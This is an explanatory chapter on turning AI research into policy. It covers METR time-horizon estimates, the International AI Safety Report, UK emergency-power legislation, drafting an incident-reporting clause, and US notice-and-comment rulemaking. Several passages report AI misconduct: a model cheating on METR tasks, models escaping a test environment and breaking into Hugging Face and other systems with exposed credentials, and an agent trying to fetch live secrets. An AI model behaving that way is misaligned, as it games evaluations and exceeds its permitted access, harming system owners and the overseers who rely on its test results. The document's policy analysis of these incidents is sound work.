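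Journal review is a weaker guarantee than many outsiders assume. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) summarises attempts to repeat published research in other sciences. One group repeated 100 psychology studies from three prestigious journals and got a significant result in the same direction for 36% of them. Another tried to repeat 193 cancer experiments but completed only 50, and the effects in those were 85% smaller on average. Nobody seems to have done anything comparable for AI policy research. An official should therefore ask what checks a finding has passed, even if a journal has published it.

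Colleagues can review a draft within days, but they work for the same employer as the author and often share the author's assumptions. Outside specialists are more independent, although their independence depends partly on who sets their terms. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR discloses this at the top of the page, so readers can take it into account.

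Publishing the data also lets strangers check the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, links to the raw data and the analysis code. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell. It argued that because the task topics are public, a developer could inflate its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* analysed the public data with a different statistical model, and a statistician who works with METR replied that the approach to one set of results was correct. These exchanges took place on a public forum, without a journal's delays. But no editor obliged METR to answer, and most preprints get far less attention.

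Other teams can also repeat the work. If a second team runs the same experiment and gets the same result, the first team probably didn't make a simple mistake. If it reaches the same finding with different tests or data, the official also knows the finding doesn't depend on one team's method.

The standard warning about skipping peer review comes from economics. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that annual growth falls by about two percent when a country's external debt reaches 60% of its national income. Supporters of spending cuts used the paper after the financial crisis. Other economists later found errors in the calculations and no common pattern across rich countries. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*'s annual conference issue, which doesn't go through the journal's usual peer review. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams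 repeat an argument that governments also used the paper to support the eurozone's 60% debt limit. That limit dates from 1992, so the paper can only have been an extra reason to enforce it.

One proposal is for AI researchers to adopt three practices from other fields. The first is preregistration, in which researchers publish their prediction and experimental design before running the experiment, so they can't present a chance pattern as one they predicted. They would also use larger samples, which is easier in AI than in medicine because a team can test a model again without recruiting patients. Finally, they would publish negative results, so that officials hear about the tests a model failed as well as the ones it passed.

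Preregistration may make the timing problem worse, since researchers who have tried it report longer projects and more stress, though they still recommend it. It also needs the agreement of conferences and journals. A policy team can adopt a simpler version on its own by writing down what it expects to find before opening the data and giving that note to the official along with the result.

### The International AI Safety Report

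Officials rarely have time to sort through hundreds of preprints, so governments sometimes pay for experts to do it. The main example in AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which is part of a series that countries asked for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned it, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and its AI Security Institute provides staff.

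Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and leads a team of more than 30 writers, including Bommasani and Casper. The writers come mostly from universities, think tanks and research nonprofits, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. Governments nominated the members of a separate advisory panel, which has one representative each from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries include China but not the United States.

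Outside specialists review the early drafts. Senior advisers, the panel, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers can therefore object to what the report says about their own products, but the writers decide what goes in.

The writers don't require their sources to have passed peer review. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that they judge a source by its originality, impact, and openness about its methods, limitations and opposing views.

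The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably helps governments with very different policies to support it. But its writers still influence policy by choosing what to cover. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, so an official who reads it won't get a complete list of what worries experts.

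A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In March, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Most of that gap comes from the success rate required, since METR's estimate for the same model at an 80% success rate was only a little over an hour.

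### A consensus process for AI researchers

Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis available, but he argues that nobody has the job of getting AI researchers to agree. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on that job. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he thinks officials would trust its reputation.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts selects the authors. The authors discuss the evidence until they agree, without voting, and use standard terms to describe any remaining uncertainty. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

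For NeurIPS, he proposes a standing working group, a conference section for papers that build agreement, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He would start with questions that governments already need answered. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers haven't agreed which methods those are.

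Bommasani expects many researchers to say that policy is outside the conference's scope. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that choosing a reliable test is a scientific question. He expects others to say that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure.

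Bommasani also admits that the IPCC's search for consensus may lead it to play down extreme outcomes. This is a serious problem for AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A NeurIPS group would also have to work far faster than the IPCC, which has published six assessments in 37 years. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this. Since he wrote the proposal, the United Nations has set up its own scientific panel on AI.

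### Reporting METR's results to an official

Suppose an official asks a researcher how long a task the newest AI models can handle. METR's time horizons are the obvious source. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which take a person anything from a second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each one eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

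Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also penalised high values of β, which METR now describes as a mistake. The penalty made the curves too flat and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent results by up to 20%. A researcher who had told an official in February that a model's horizon was 15 hours might have had to correct the figure to 12 hours in March.

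Other choices can matter more. Opus 4.6's corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, but it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out publicly available tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In January, METR (2026) also reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

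In June, METR (2026) published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimates depend heavily on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
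| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A misleading sentence for the official would be:

> GPT-5.6 Sol can now work on its own for 270 hours.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone, and the model may finish much sooner. The sentence also leaves out that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, and that the figure counts cheating as success. Citing GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 11.3 hours and Opus 4.6's score of 12 as evidence that progress has stopped would be just as misleading, because the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between them.

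A sound version takes more words:

In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Under METR's standard scoring, the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person about 11 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rises above 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

Whether this is too vague for the official to act on depends on the decision. If the official only needs to know whether AI models can sometimes complete a full day's programming work, the answer is probably yes. But suppose a draft rule requires an outside audit for any model with a horizon above eight hours. Opus 4.6 would need an audit only if METR includes the public tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eight hours falls inside the range of uncertainty even under the standard scoring.

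The researcher should therefore advise the official against writing a bare number of hours into the rule. The rule would have to specify the tasks, the success rate, how cheating is treated, and who updates these terms when METR changes its method. It would also need a second trigger for models without a figure, because METR sometimes skips a new model.

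## Writing briefs, fact sheets and draft legal text

Once researchers know what their evidence supports, they have to choose how to present it. The same finding might go to an adviser as a one-page memo, to a committee as questions for a witness, or to a government lawyer as a draft clause. Nobody seems to have surveyed the usual length of these documents or how long they take to write, so the figures below are rough estimates. Except for the long report, the estimates assume that the research already exists.

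| Product | Main reader | Usual length | Time to produce | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-page memo | One official or adviser with a decision to make | One page | A day or two | Explains the subject but asks for nothing |
| Policy brief | Officials and staff working on the issue | 2 to 8 pages | 2 to 6 weeks | Recommends something the reader has no power to do |
| Long report | Specialists in government, other researchers, journalists | 30 to 100 pages | 3 months to a year | Comes out after the decision |
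| Hearing questions | A legislator's staff | 5 to 10 questions | Hours to a few days | Lets the witness reply with a general assurance |
| Rapid analysis of an event | Officials and journalists | 1 to 4 pages | 1 to 3 days | Treats early reports as settled |
| Draft legal text | Legislators' staff and government lawyers | One clause to a whole bill | Weeks to months, with a lawyer | Leaves its main terms undefined |

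One organisation may use several of these formats for the same subject. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a full research report on emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), part of a RAND series on timely policy issues, covers damaging AI incidents and puts the key takeaways on the second page, before the argument.

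Good hearing questions are hard to write. If a legislator asks an AI company's chief executive whether the company tests its models for safety, the answer will be yes. A better question is in how many of the last ten safety tests the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and whether the company told the government. The executive must then give a number, refuse to answer, or admit to not knowing, and any of these is useful to the committee.

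Writers of rapid analysis have the opposite problem of knowing too little. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI later added that the models had also used exposed login details on other services, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A note written on the first day would have understated the incident. Writers can reduce the harm from such errors by dating the note, separating what the company has confirmed from what they infer, and sending a correction to everyone who received the original.

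### A report on AI emergencies

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published a report by Tommy Shaffer Shane on how well Britain is prepared for AI emergencies, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Shaffer Shane had already argued for part of the report's plan in an earlier paper. *AI incident reporting* counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents in news reports since 2014 and noted that authorities in aviation and medicine collect and investigate such failures.

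Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary of the 2025 report for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the problem as CLTR saw it. Major incidents are becoming more likely as AI spreads, Britain's safeguards depend heavily on voluntary promises from AI companies, and ministers lack the legal powers to intervene in a crisis. Shaffer Shane told TIME that officials might need action within hours but have only laws that are 20 or 50 years old and were written for other purposes.

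The report has 34 proposals, which CLTR hoped the government would put into its long-delayed AI bill. They fall under four objectives that CLTR adapted from Britain's approach to biological security:

- **Anticipation:** the government gets information about threats from advanced AI.
- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the risks they already know about.
- **Preparation:** officials and leading AI companies regularly rehearse an emergency.
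- **Response:** ministers can demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to a model.

CLTR also wanted AI companies to report serious incidents and the government to publish a national AI security strategy. Parliament would have to grant the powers, ministers would use them, and companies would have to comply. The report therefore had several audiences, but the most important was the people preparing the bill. CLTR timed publication for the governing Labour Party's annual conference and gave TIME an advance copy.

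The proposals also reflect a political judgement. The EU's AI Act, which regulates models directly, has drawn scorn from Washington. CLTR instead proposed preparing for the consequences of AI models. Shaffer Shane accepted that this meant "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". One drawback of the compromise is that an emergency power does little about a model that people have already downloaded.

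### What the government has done since

A year later, the AI bill had still not appeared, and ministers used a different one. In November 2025, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had announced in July 2024, long before CLTR's report. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), the original version already let the Technology Secretary direct regulators, and the organisations they supervise, to respond to cyber threats to national security, a power that covered cyber attacks in general.

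In 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment much closer to CLTR's idea of restricting access to a model. It would have let ministers shut down an AI system, or the datacentre running it, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the amendment but the government had not endorsed it.

The government went further after the Hugging Face attack. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and considering how the Bill could help them identify near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He did not announce an AI security strategy. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the announcement contained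 no new power, timetable or duty on developers.

A week later, the government tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Detailed rules and a consultation are to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She fears that developers will delay British releases, and cites GovAI's finding that they already delay or withhold 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States. But Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak, because it lets the government gather information only after an incident and leaves near-miss reporting voluntary. The clause's reach will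 depend heavily on the detailed rules.

By 30 November 2026, the Bill had not become law. That day the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Swift incident reporting by developers, CLTR's most modest request, was still an aim. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* lists it among the things Burnham wanted other countries to agree to.

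Some of this resembles what CLTR asked for, but that doesn't show the report caused it. Miller says people widely regard the Hugging Face attack as the reason for the clause on AI agents. Writers can learn more from the fact that the proposals outlived the bill they were meant for. An incident-reporting duty can move from an AI bill to a cyber bill with little rewriting if it doesn't depend on the other 33 proposals.

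### The same argument as a journal article

A journal article would need a narrower claim, such as "the government lacks the necessary powers", which a legal scholar could test. The scholar would choose several possible emergencies, list every existing power a minister might use in each, and check whether each power applies to the company, how quickly it would take effect, and what penalty it carries.

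Reviewers would probably ask about the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. These could plausibly cover an AI attack on the electricity grid, but it is much less clear that they could make a company in California switch off a model. The article would have to address that question, and its answer might be that the gap in powers concerns foreign companies more than AI.

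*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a paper about the United States, proposes rules for AI developers. These include making a "national security case" before deploying an advanced model and notifying a government agency of incidents. The paper defends each part of its proposal by pointing to similar American rules in other security-critical sectors. This method shows where a proposal comes from, which helps other scholars criticise it. But a rule that works for aircraft may not work for AI, because an AI incident may be harder to detect than a plane crash.

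The journal article could drop most of the 34 proposals, since it needs one well-supported claim. It would also leave out CLTR's reasons for not regulating models directly, because they rest on a guess about how Washington will react, not a finding. The policy report can omit the survey of earlier scholarship, the method for choosing emergencies and the full case against its own conclusion. Ministers won't miss these, but a company's lawyers may look for them when they oppose the bill.

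Journal review might also have delayed the article past October 2026, when the government tabled its clause.

### From recommendation to legal text

In Britain, specialist government lawyers write government bills from instructions that a department's own lawyers prepare. Outside researchers rarely write the final text, but they can answer the questions those lawyers will ask. Campaigners sometimes draft a whole bill themselves. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel introduced in September 2026, would ban AI systems powerful enough to overcome human authorities.

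That bill shows how much depends on definitions. It defines artificial superintelligence, as quoted by Mondaq, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition captures what ControlAI fears, but developers have to know whether a system is banned before they build it, and there is no agreed test for this capability. The definition might also cover a hacking program that can disable a police control room.

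The government's own clause has a similar weakness. It applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but Miller points out that a company can't lose oversight it never had. Miller also reports that when an MP asked the minister for an example of such a loss, he said he might have to write to her with one.

Thresholds and deadlines in legal text determine who has to comply and when. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers medium and large datacentres but not small ones. It requires organisations to notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a report within 72 hours, whereas a word like "promptly" would have let each company choose its own deadline.

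The text must also say who will do the job. CSET, for example, recommends directing OMB, the White House budget office, to lead a working group that would define a common framework for reporting AI harms. In Britain the choice is less obvious. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists twelve regulators for the existing cyber rules, and written evidence to the UK Parliament criticises the Bill because the AI Security Institute, the government's main experts on advanced AI, would receive no incident data. Even naming a department is risky, because the department may not last. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that the one that first proposed the Bill no longer exists. British laws usually avoid this problem by giving powers to "the Secretary of State", which can mean any minister of that rank.

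Enforcement needs penalties large enough to matter and a way to challenge them. The Bill ties penalties for serious breaches to a company's turnover, and Sobel's emergency amendment would let datacentre operators go to the High Court. Enforcement also needs funding. According to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, the Bill would let regulators recover their full costs but require them to show how they use the money.

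### One recommendation, rewritten

A typical recommendation on AI incidents reads:

> The government should require AI companies to report serious incidents.

Almost everybody could agree to this, partly because it leaves every difficult choice open. A drafter could start work from the following version, which is invented but borrows its deadlines from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill:

> (1) A developer must notify the Secretary of State of a serious AI incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and send a full report within 72 hours.
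>
> (2) "Developer" means a company that trains AI models, offers at least one of them to users in the United Kingdom, and belongs to a group with a worldwide turnover above £500 million in its last financial year.
>
> (3) "Serious AI incident" means an event in which one of the developer's models, during testing or use, gains access to a computer system without the system owner's permission.
>
> (4) The Secretary of State must pass each notification and report to the AI Security Institute without delay.
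>
> (5) If a developer fails to comply with subsection (1), the Secretary of State may impose a penalty of up to 2% of the group's worldwide turnover. The developer may appeal to the High Court.
>
> (6) The Secretary of State may charge developers a fee to cover the cost of handling reports.

The researcher can test the draft against real cases. The Hugging Face attack would count, because OpenAI's models entered another company's systems without permission.

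Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Because the 24 hours would start with that discovery, a company could avoid having to report by not checking. The drafter could close this loophole by starting the 24 hours when the developer "ought reasonably to have become aware" of the incident.

At HelmGuard, Miller's firm, an AI agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the firm's defences stopped it. The draft doesn't cover this attempt because the agent never gained access. It also places no duty on firms that only use AI, and the model's developer might never hear about the attempt. But the draft does cover a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, which is probably not what anyone wanted. Excluding access that the user asked for would fix that, though companies would then argue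 about what a user had asked for.

These choices determine how many officials the government needs. Suppose ten developers each report three incidents a year, and each report takes an official two weeks. That is 60 weeks of work a year, a little more than one full-time job. If failed attempts also count and each developer reports 300 a year, the government needs well over 100 officials. A researcher who recommends reporting near misses should know which of these workloads the proposal would create.

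The £500 million threshold is also debatable, because a small company can build a dangerous model. But it gives officials something specific to disagree with, which the original sentence did not.

### The SCOPE trial

The best experimental evidence on short written materials comes from health policy. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested whether fact sheets changed how US state legislators wrote about COVID-19. They randomly assigned 3,034 legislators on health committees to receive the fact sheets and 1,016 to a control group that received nothing. They made the control group smaller because they thought it unethical to withhold information from more people than necessary during a pandemic.

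From March 2020 to March 2021, the legislators and their staff received up to 75 emails, about one or two a week. Each was sent in a researcher's name. It introduced the sender, explained why the subject mattered at that moment, linked to the fact sheet and offered to answer questions. The fact sheets summarised a body of research in one or two pages of plain language. They covered the pandemic's effects on violence, drug use, jobs and other matters, as well as public health advice such as mask wearing. The team chose topics partly from questions that legislative staff had asked, and ran small experiments to find out which emails reached more people.

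Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19, up to June 2021, for about 200 phrases such as "data shows" and "evidence-based".

| Language in posts about COVID-19 | Rate relative to the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any research language | 1.24 | 1.04 to 1.48 |
| Research-based concepts, such as risk factors | 1.28 | 1.05 to 1.56 |
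| Technical language about data and analysis | 1.67 | 1.03 to 2.07 |
| Producing or sharing new knowledge | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.64 |

Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more posts with research language. They also wrote 67% more with technical language, but this result is less certain than it looks. The article's text gives a p-value of 0.004, while its table gives 0.04. The confidence interval starts at 1.03, which fits 0.04 better. Scott and colleagues also tested eight categories of language, which makes a chance result more likely. Three categories showed no significant difference, and two were too rare to interpret.

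According to the abstract, the legislators also wrote 31% fewer posts about producing new knowledge, but a ratio of 0.31 means 69% fewer. Such posts were very rare in both groups, and Scott and colleagues can only guess why the legislators wrote fewer. Perhaps legislators who received plenty of research saw less need for more.

The effect was small in absolute terms. About 70% of the legislators wrote no posts that combined COVID-19 with research language. The group that received emails averaged 1.59 such posts over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails produced 789 additional posts, or about one for every four offices.

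The trial measured words in social media posts, and it doesn't show that any legislator voted differently or that any law changed. Scott and colleagues didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator could raise the score by writing "data shows" before a false claim. Some legislators may just have picked up phrases from the emails, since the search included concepts that the fact sheets used.

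The trial also does not show that a two-page fact sheet works better than a ten-page report, because the control group received neither. Each mailing led to an average of two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify, so part of the effect may come from personal contact, which other trials have tested separately. Scott and colleagues warn against applying the results to other subjects or periods, and AI policy in 2026 differs from the trial in both subject and period.

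### Briefs drafted by language models

Language models can now produce a fact sheet in seconds, so it matters how good their drafts are. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs. It collected 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief on the same work, mostly in *Nature* journals on subjects such as energy and climate change, and used those briefs as the standard.

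Wu and colleagues identified four kinds of failure in examples that experts reviewed. Models left out important findings or methods, and sometimes invented numbers or claims about causes. Their language was often too technical or wordy for officials, and their recommendations tended to be vague and poorly supported. Even the stronger models had substantial room for improvement.

Wu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on 639 additional pairs of papers and briefs. After training, one of them, Google's Gemma-27B, scored higher on the benchmark than GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Because standard measures of word overlap failed to capture the quality of a brief, Wu and colleagues used a language model to score the briefs, with a method meant to match expert opinion. Another language model had polished the training examples, using three of the 85 human briefs as a guide.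 The gain is therefore hard to interpret, since Gemma may partly have learned a style that the scoring model rates highly.

No official used any of these briefs to make a decision, and the papers were not about AI regulation. The models are also old now. Newer ones may well invent fewer numbers, but there seems to be no comparable test of models from 2026.

Checking a draft against its source won't catch every error either, because the source itself may be wrong. An official given a model's perfect summary of the SCOPE abstract would read that legislators wrote 31% fewer posts about producing new knowledge, so someone still has to check the abstract against the results table.

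## Answering government requests for comment

A researcher who has drafted a clause can put it before the government without a friendly legislator by sending it to a US agency, either as a comment on a draft rule or in reply to a request for information. In such a request, the agency asks for evidence or views, often before it has drafted anything.

### How notice and comment works

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the procedure for making rules, which lawyers call notice and comment.

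1. The agency drafts a rule, using a power that Congress has given it. Companies and campaign groups often lobby it at this stage, and the White House reviews the most important drafts.
2. The agency publishes the draft in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with its reasons and often a list of numbered questions. It also opens a docket, a public online file for the rule.
3. Anyone can comment, usually for 30 to 60 days.
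4. Staff read the comments and decide which points call for an answer or a change.
5. The agency publishes the final rule, explains it and responds to the significant comments.
6. People who object to the rule can sue. A court may strike it down if the agency failed to consider or rebut valid comments, as the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Public Comments on Agency Rulemaking* (2022) explains.

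An agency may have to respond to a single comment showing that a rule's cost estimate is wrong, but a thousand comments that only oppose the rule give it little to answer, because agencies don't count comments as votes. Courts generally regard a comment as significant if it makes a relevant point that, if correct, would call for a change to the rule. The agency can still reject the point if it gives a reason.

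*The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how the legal basis of this duty has changed. For decades, courts considered an agency's responses to comments only as part of judging whether the rule itself was reasonable. In 2015, the Supreme Court described responding to significant comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Comments can also matter after the rule is final, because people who challenge it in court can rely on them, according to Lawyers Defending American Democracy's *Public Commenting Tips* (2026). *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) summarises research which found that organised interests tend to send very long comments that seem meant to fill the record for later lawsuits, whereas individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information.

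Another legal requirement limits what a comment can achieve. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, meaning that readers of the draft could have anticipated the changes. If a draft asks only where to set a compute threshold, and a researcher persuades the agency to add a trigger based on safety tests, the agency may have to publish a new draft and start again. The researcher should suggest the trigger before the draft appears, when adding it takes the agency much less work.

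Agencies can also skip the procedure when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) examined rules that six US science agencies issued between January and July 2025 and objected to those that became final without a published draft.

### Requests for information and foreign consultations

The US government has done much of its consultation on AI through requests for information, including the one that preceded the US AI Action Plan. These come earlier than a proposed rule, so researchers have more room to change how officials see the problem. But an agency generally has no duty to respond to the comments it receives, and people usually can't sue it for ignoring them.

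| | What the government publishes | Usual time to reply | What it does with the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule | A full draft, with reasons | 30 to 60 days | Must consider them and answer the significant ones |
| US request for information | Questions, usually without a draft | Often 30 to 60 days | Whatever it chooses |
| UK consultation | A policy proposal or options, sometimes with a draft | No fixed period, often 6 to 12 weeks | Must consider them conscientiously, and normally publishes a response |
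| EU public consultation | A questionnaire on the problem and the options | 12 weeks | Publishes a summary, under its own guidelines |

British ministers have no general legal duty to consult, although some laws require it. When they do consult, courts expect them to ask while the decision is still open and to give people enough information and time to reply. The European Commission consults before it proposes a law, then takes further comments on the proposal. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, the United States is unusual among developed countries in asking everybody to comment on a complete draft, while many others concentrate on selected stakeholders.

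*A missed opportunity for public health* shows how consultation replies can drop out of the Commission's drafts. It compared successive drafts of an impact assessment for EU rules on advertising unhealthy products to children. The first draft used consultation input 26 times, the second 12 times and the final version 13 times. The first draft reported health organisations' view that the existing rules on food advertising did not work, and the second left this out. An American agency could also have rejected this criticism, but it would have had to explain why if the criticism was significant.

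### What commenters on AI cite

The most detailed study of AI comments is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by four researchers at the University of Washington. They searched the *Federal Register* for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, the team removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals. They also removed duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. The study therefore covers long submissions and leaves out what most members of the public wrote.

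The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. Compared with 101 hand-marked comments, the model found about four in five of the links and footnotes, and about four in five of those it returned were correct. The team then sorted the sources by web address and by looking them up in academic databases. It used Claude Opus 5 to search the web for the remaining sources and kept only the answers with a high confidence rating from that model. The team checked 623 of these answers and found 620 to be correct.

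The final count was 26,540 citations. More than half were to websites, and about a fifth were to research articles.

Longer comments have more citations, so the team used a regression to compare commenters at equal length. Its result amounts to this formula:

Expected citations = 4.0 × k × (w ÷ w₀)^1.26

Here w is the number of words in the comment, w₀ is the typical length, and k depends on who wrote it. For businesses, k is 1.

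| Commenter | k | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |

A business comment of typical length has about four citations, while one from a university or civil society organisation has between nine and ten. A comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations.

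The gap is wider for research articles alone. Universities cite them at 7.84 times the rate of businesses, according to the paper's text. One of the paper's figures shows 8.16 instead, but the text is right, because the regression table in the appendix gives coefficients of 0.348 and 1.711 for university comments, and e^(0.348 + 1.711) is 7.84. The table covers only 26 dockets, although it includes all 2,664 comments, so the other 14 dockets apparently contributed no comments to the analysis.

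Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. This share did not differ significantly between types of commenter after the team accounted for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later passed peer review, and some of the rest may have been too recent to have done so. Officials who read comments on AI therefore have to judge unreviewed work from all types of commenter.

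Slightly more than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

Universities had written 40.3% of the research they cited, while businesses had written 15.6% of theirs. These results contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses do stand out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64.1% of their citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities.

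The team interprets these patterns as signs of which commenters act as honest brokers, who widen an agency's options, and which act as issue advocates, who argue for one of them. It also doubts that companies are overwhelming regulators with technical information through comments alone. But a citation count is a poor measure of how much evidence a comment contains. A company that reports what it spent on a safety test may cite nothing and still supply evidence that nobody else has, while a university could cite fifty papers that the agency already knows.

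### Whether comments change rules

The study also can't show whether any of these citations influenced the government. The team didn't examine why commenters cited each source, and many of the dockets have not produced a regulation to compare with the comments. Even a match between a comment and a rule would be weak evidence of influence. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, counted 23 requests from trade associations about one Trump-era EPA rule and concluded that the agency had adopted 79% of them, but the agency may have wanted the same things from the start.

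Research on other subjects comes closer to measuring influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule stayed the same about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court while keeping control of its content.

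A researcher whose comment is cited in a final rule should therefore not assume that it changed anything. The two-thirds figure isn't a failure rate, though, because a comment that defends a strict draft against industry objections succeeds when the text stays the same.

The same paper reports a survey by Topazian and colleagues of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Their advice is useful because they did the job, but they may remember relying on evidence more than they did. They also worked in a field with established ways of measuring pollution, while researchers still disagree about how to test AI models.

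Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. Wording changes are easier for agencies to accept, but they may matter less.

A comment's detail seems to matter more than the commenter's status. Kinnard (2026) studied comments by members of Congress on rules the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments than to those from committee chairs or members of the majority party. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations in the final rules, and Love's results suggest that many such citations come without any change to the rule.

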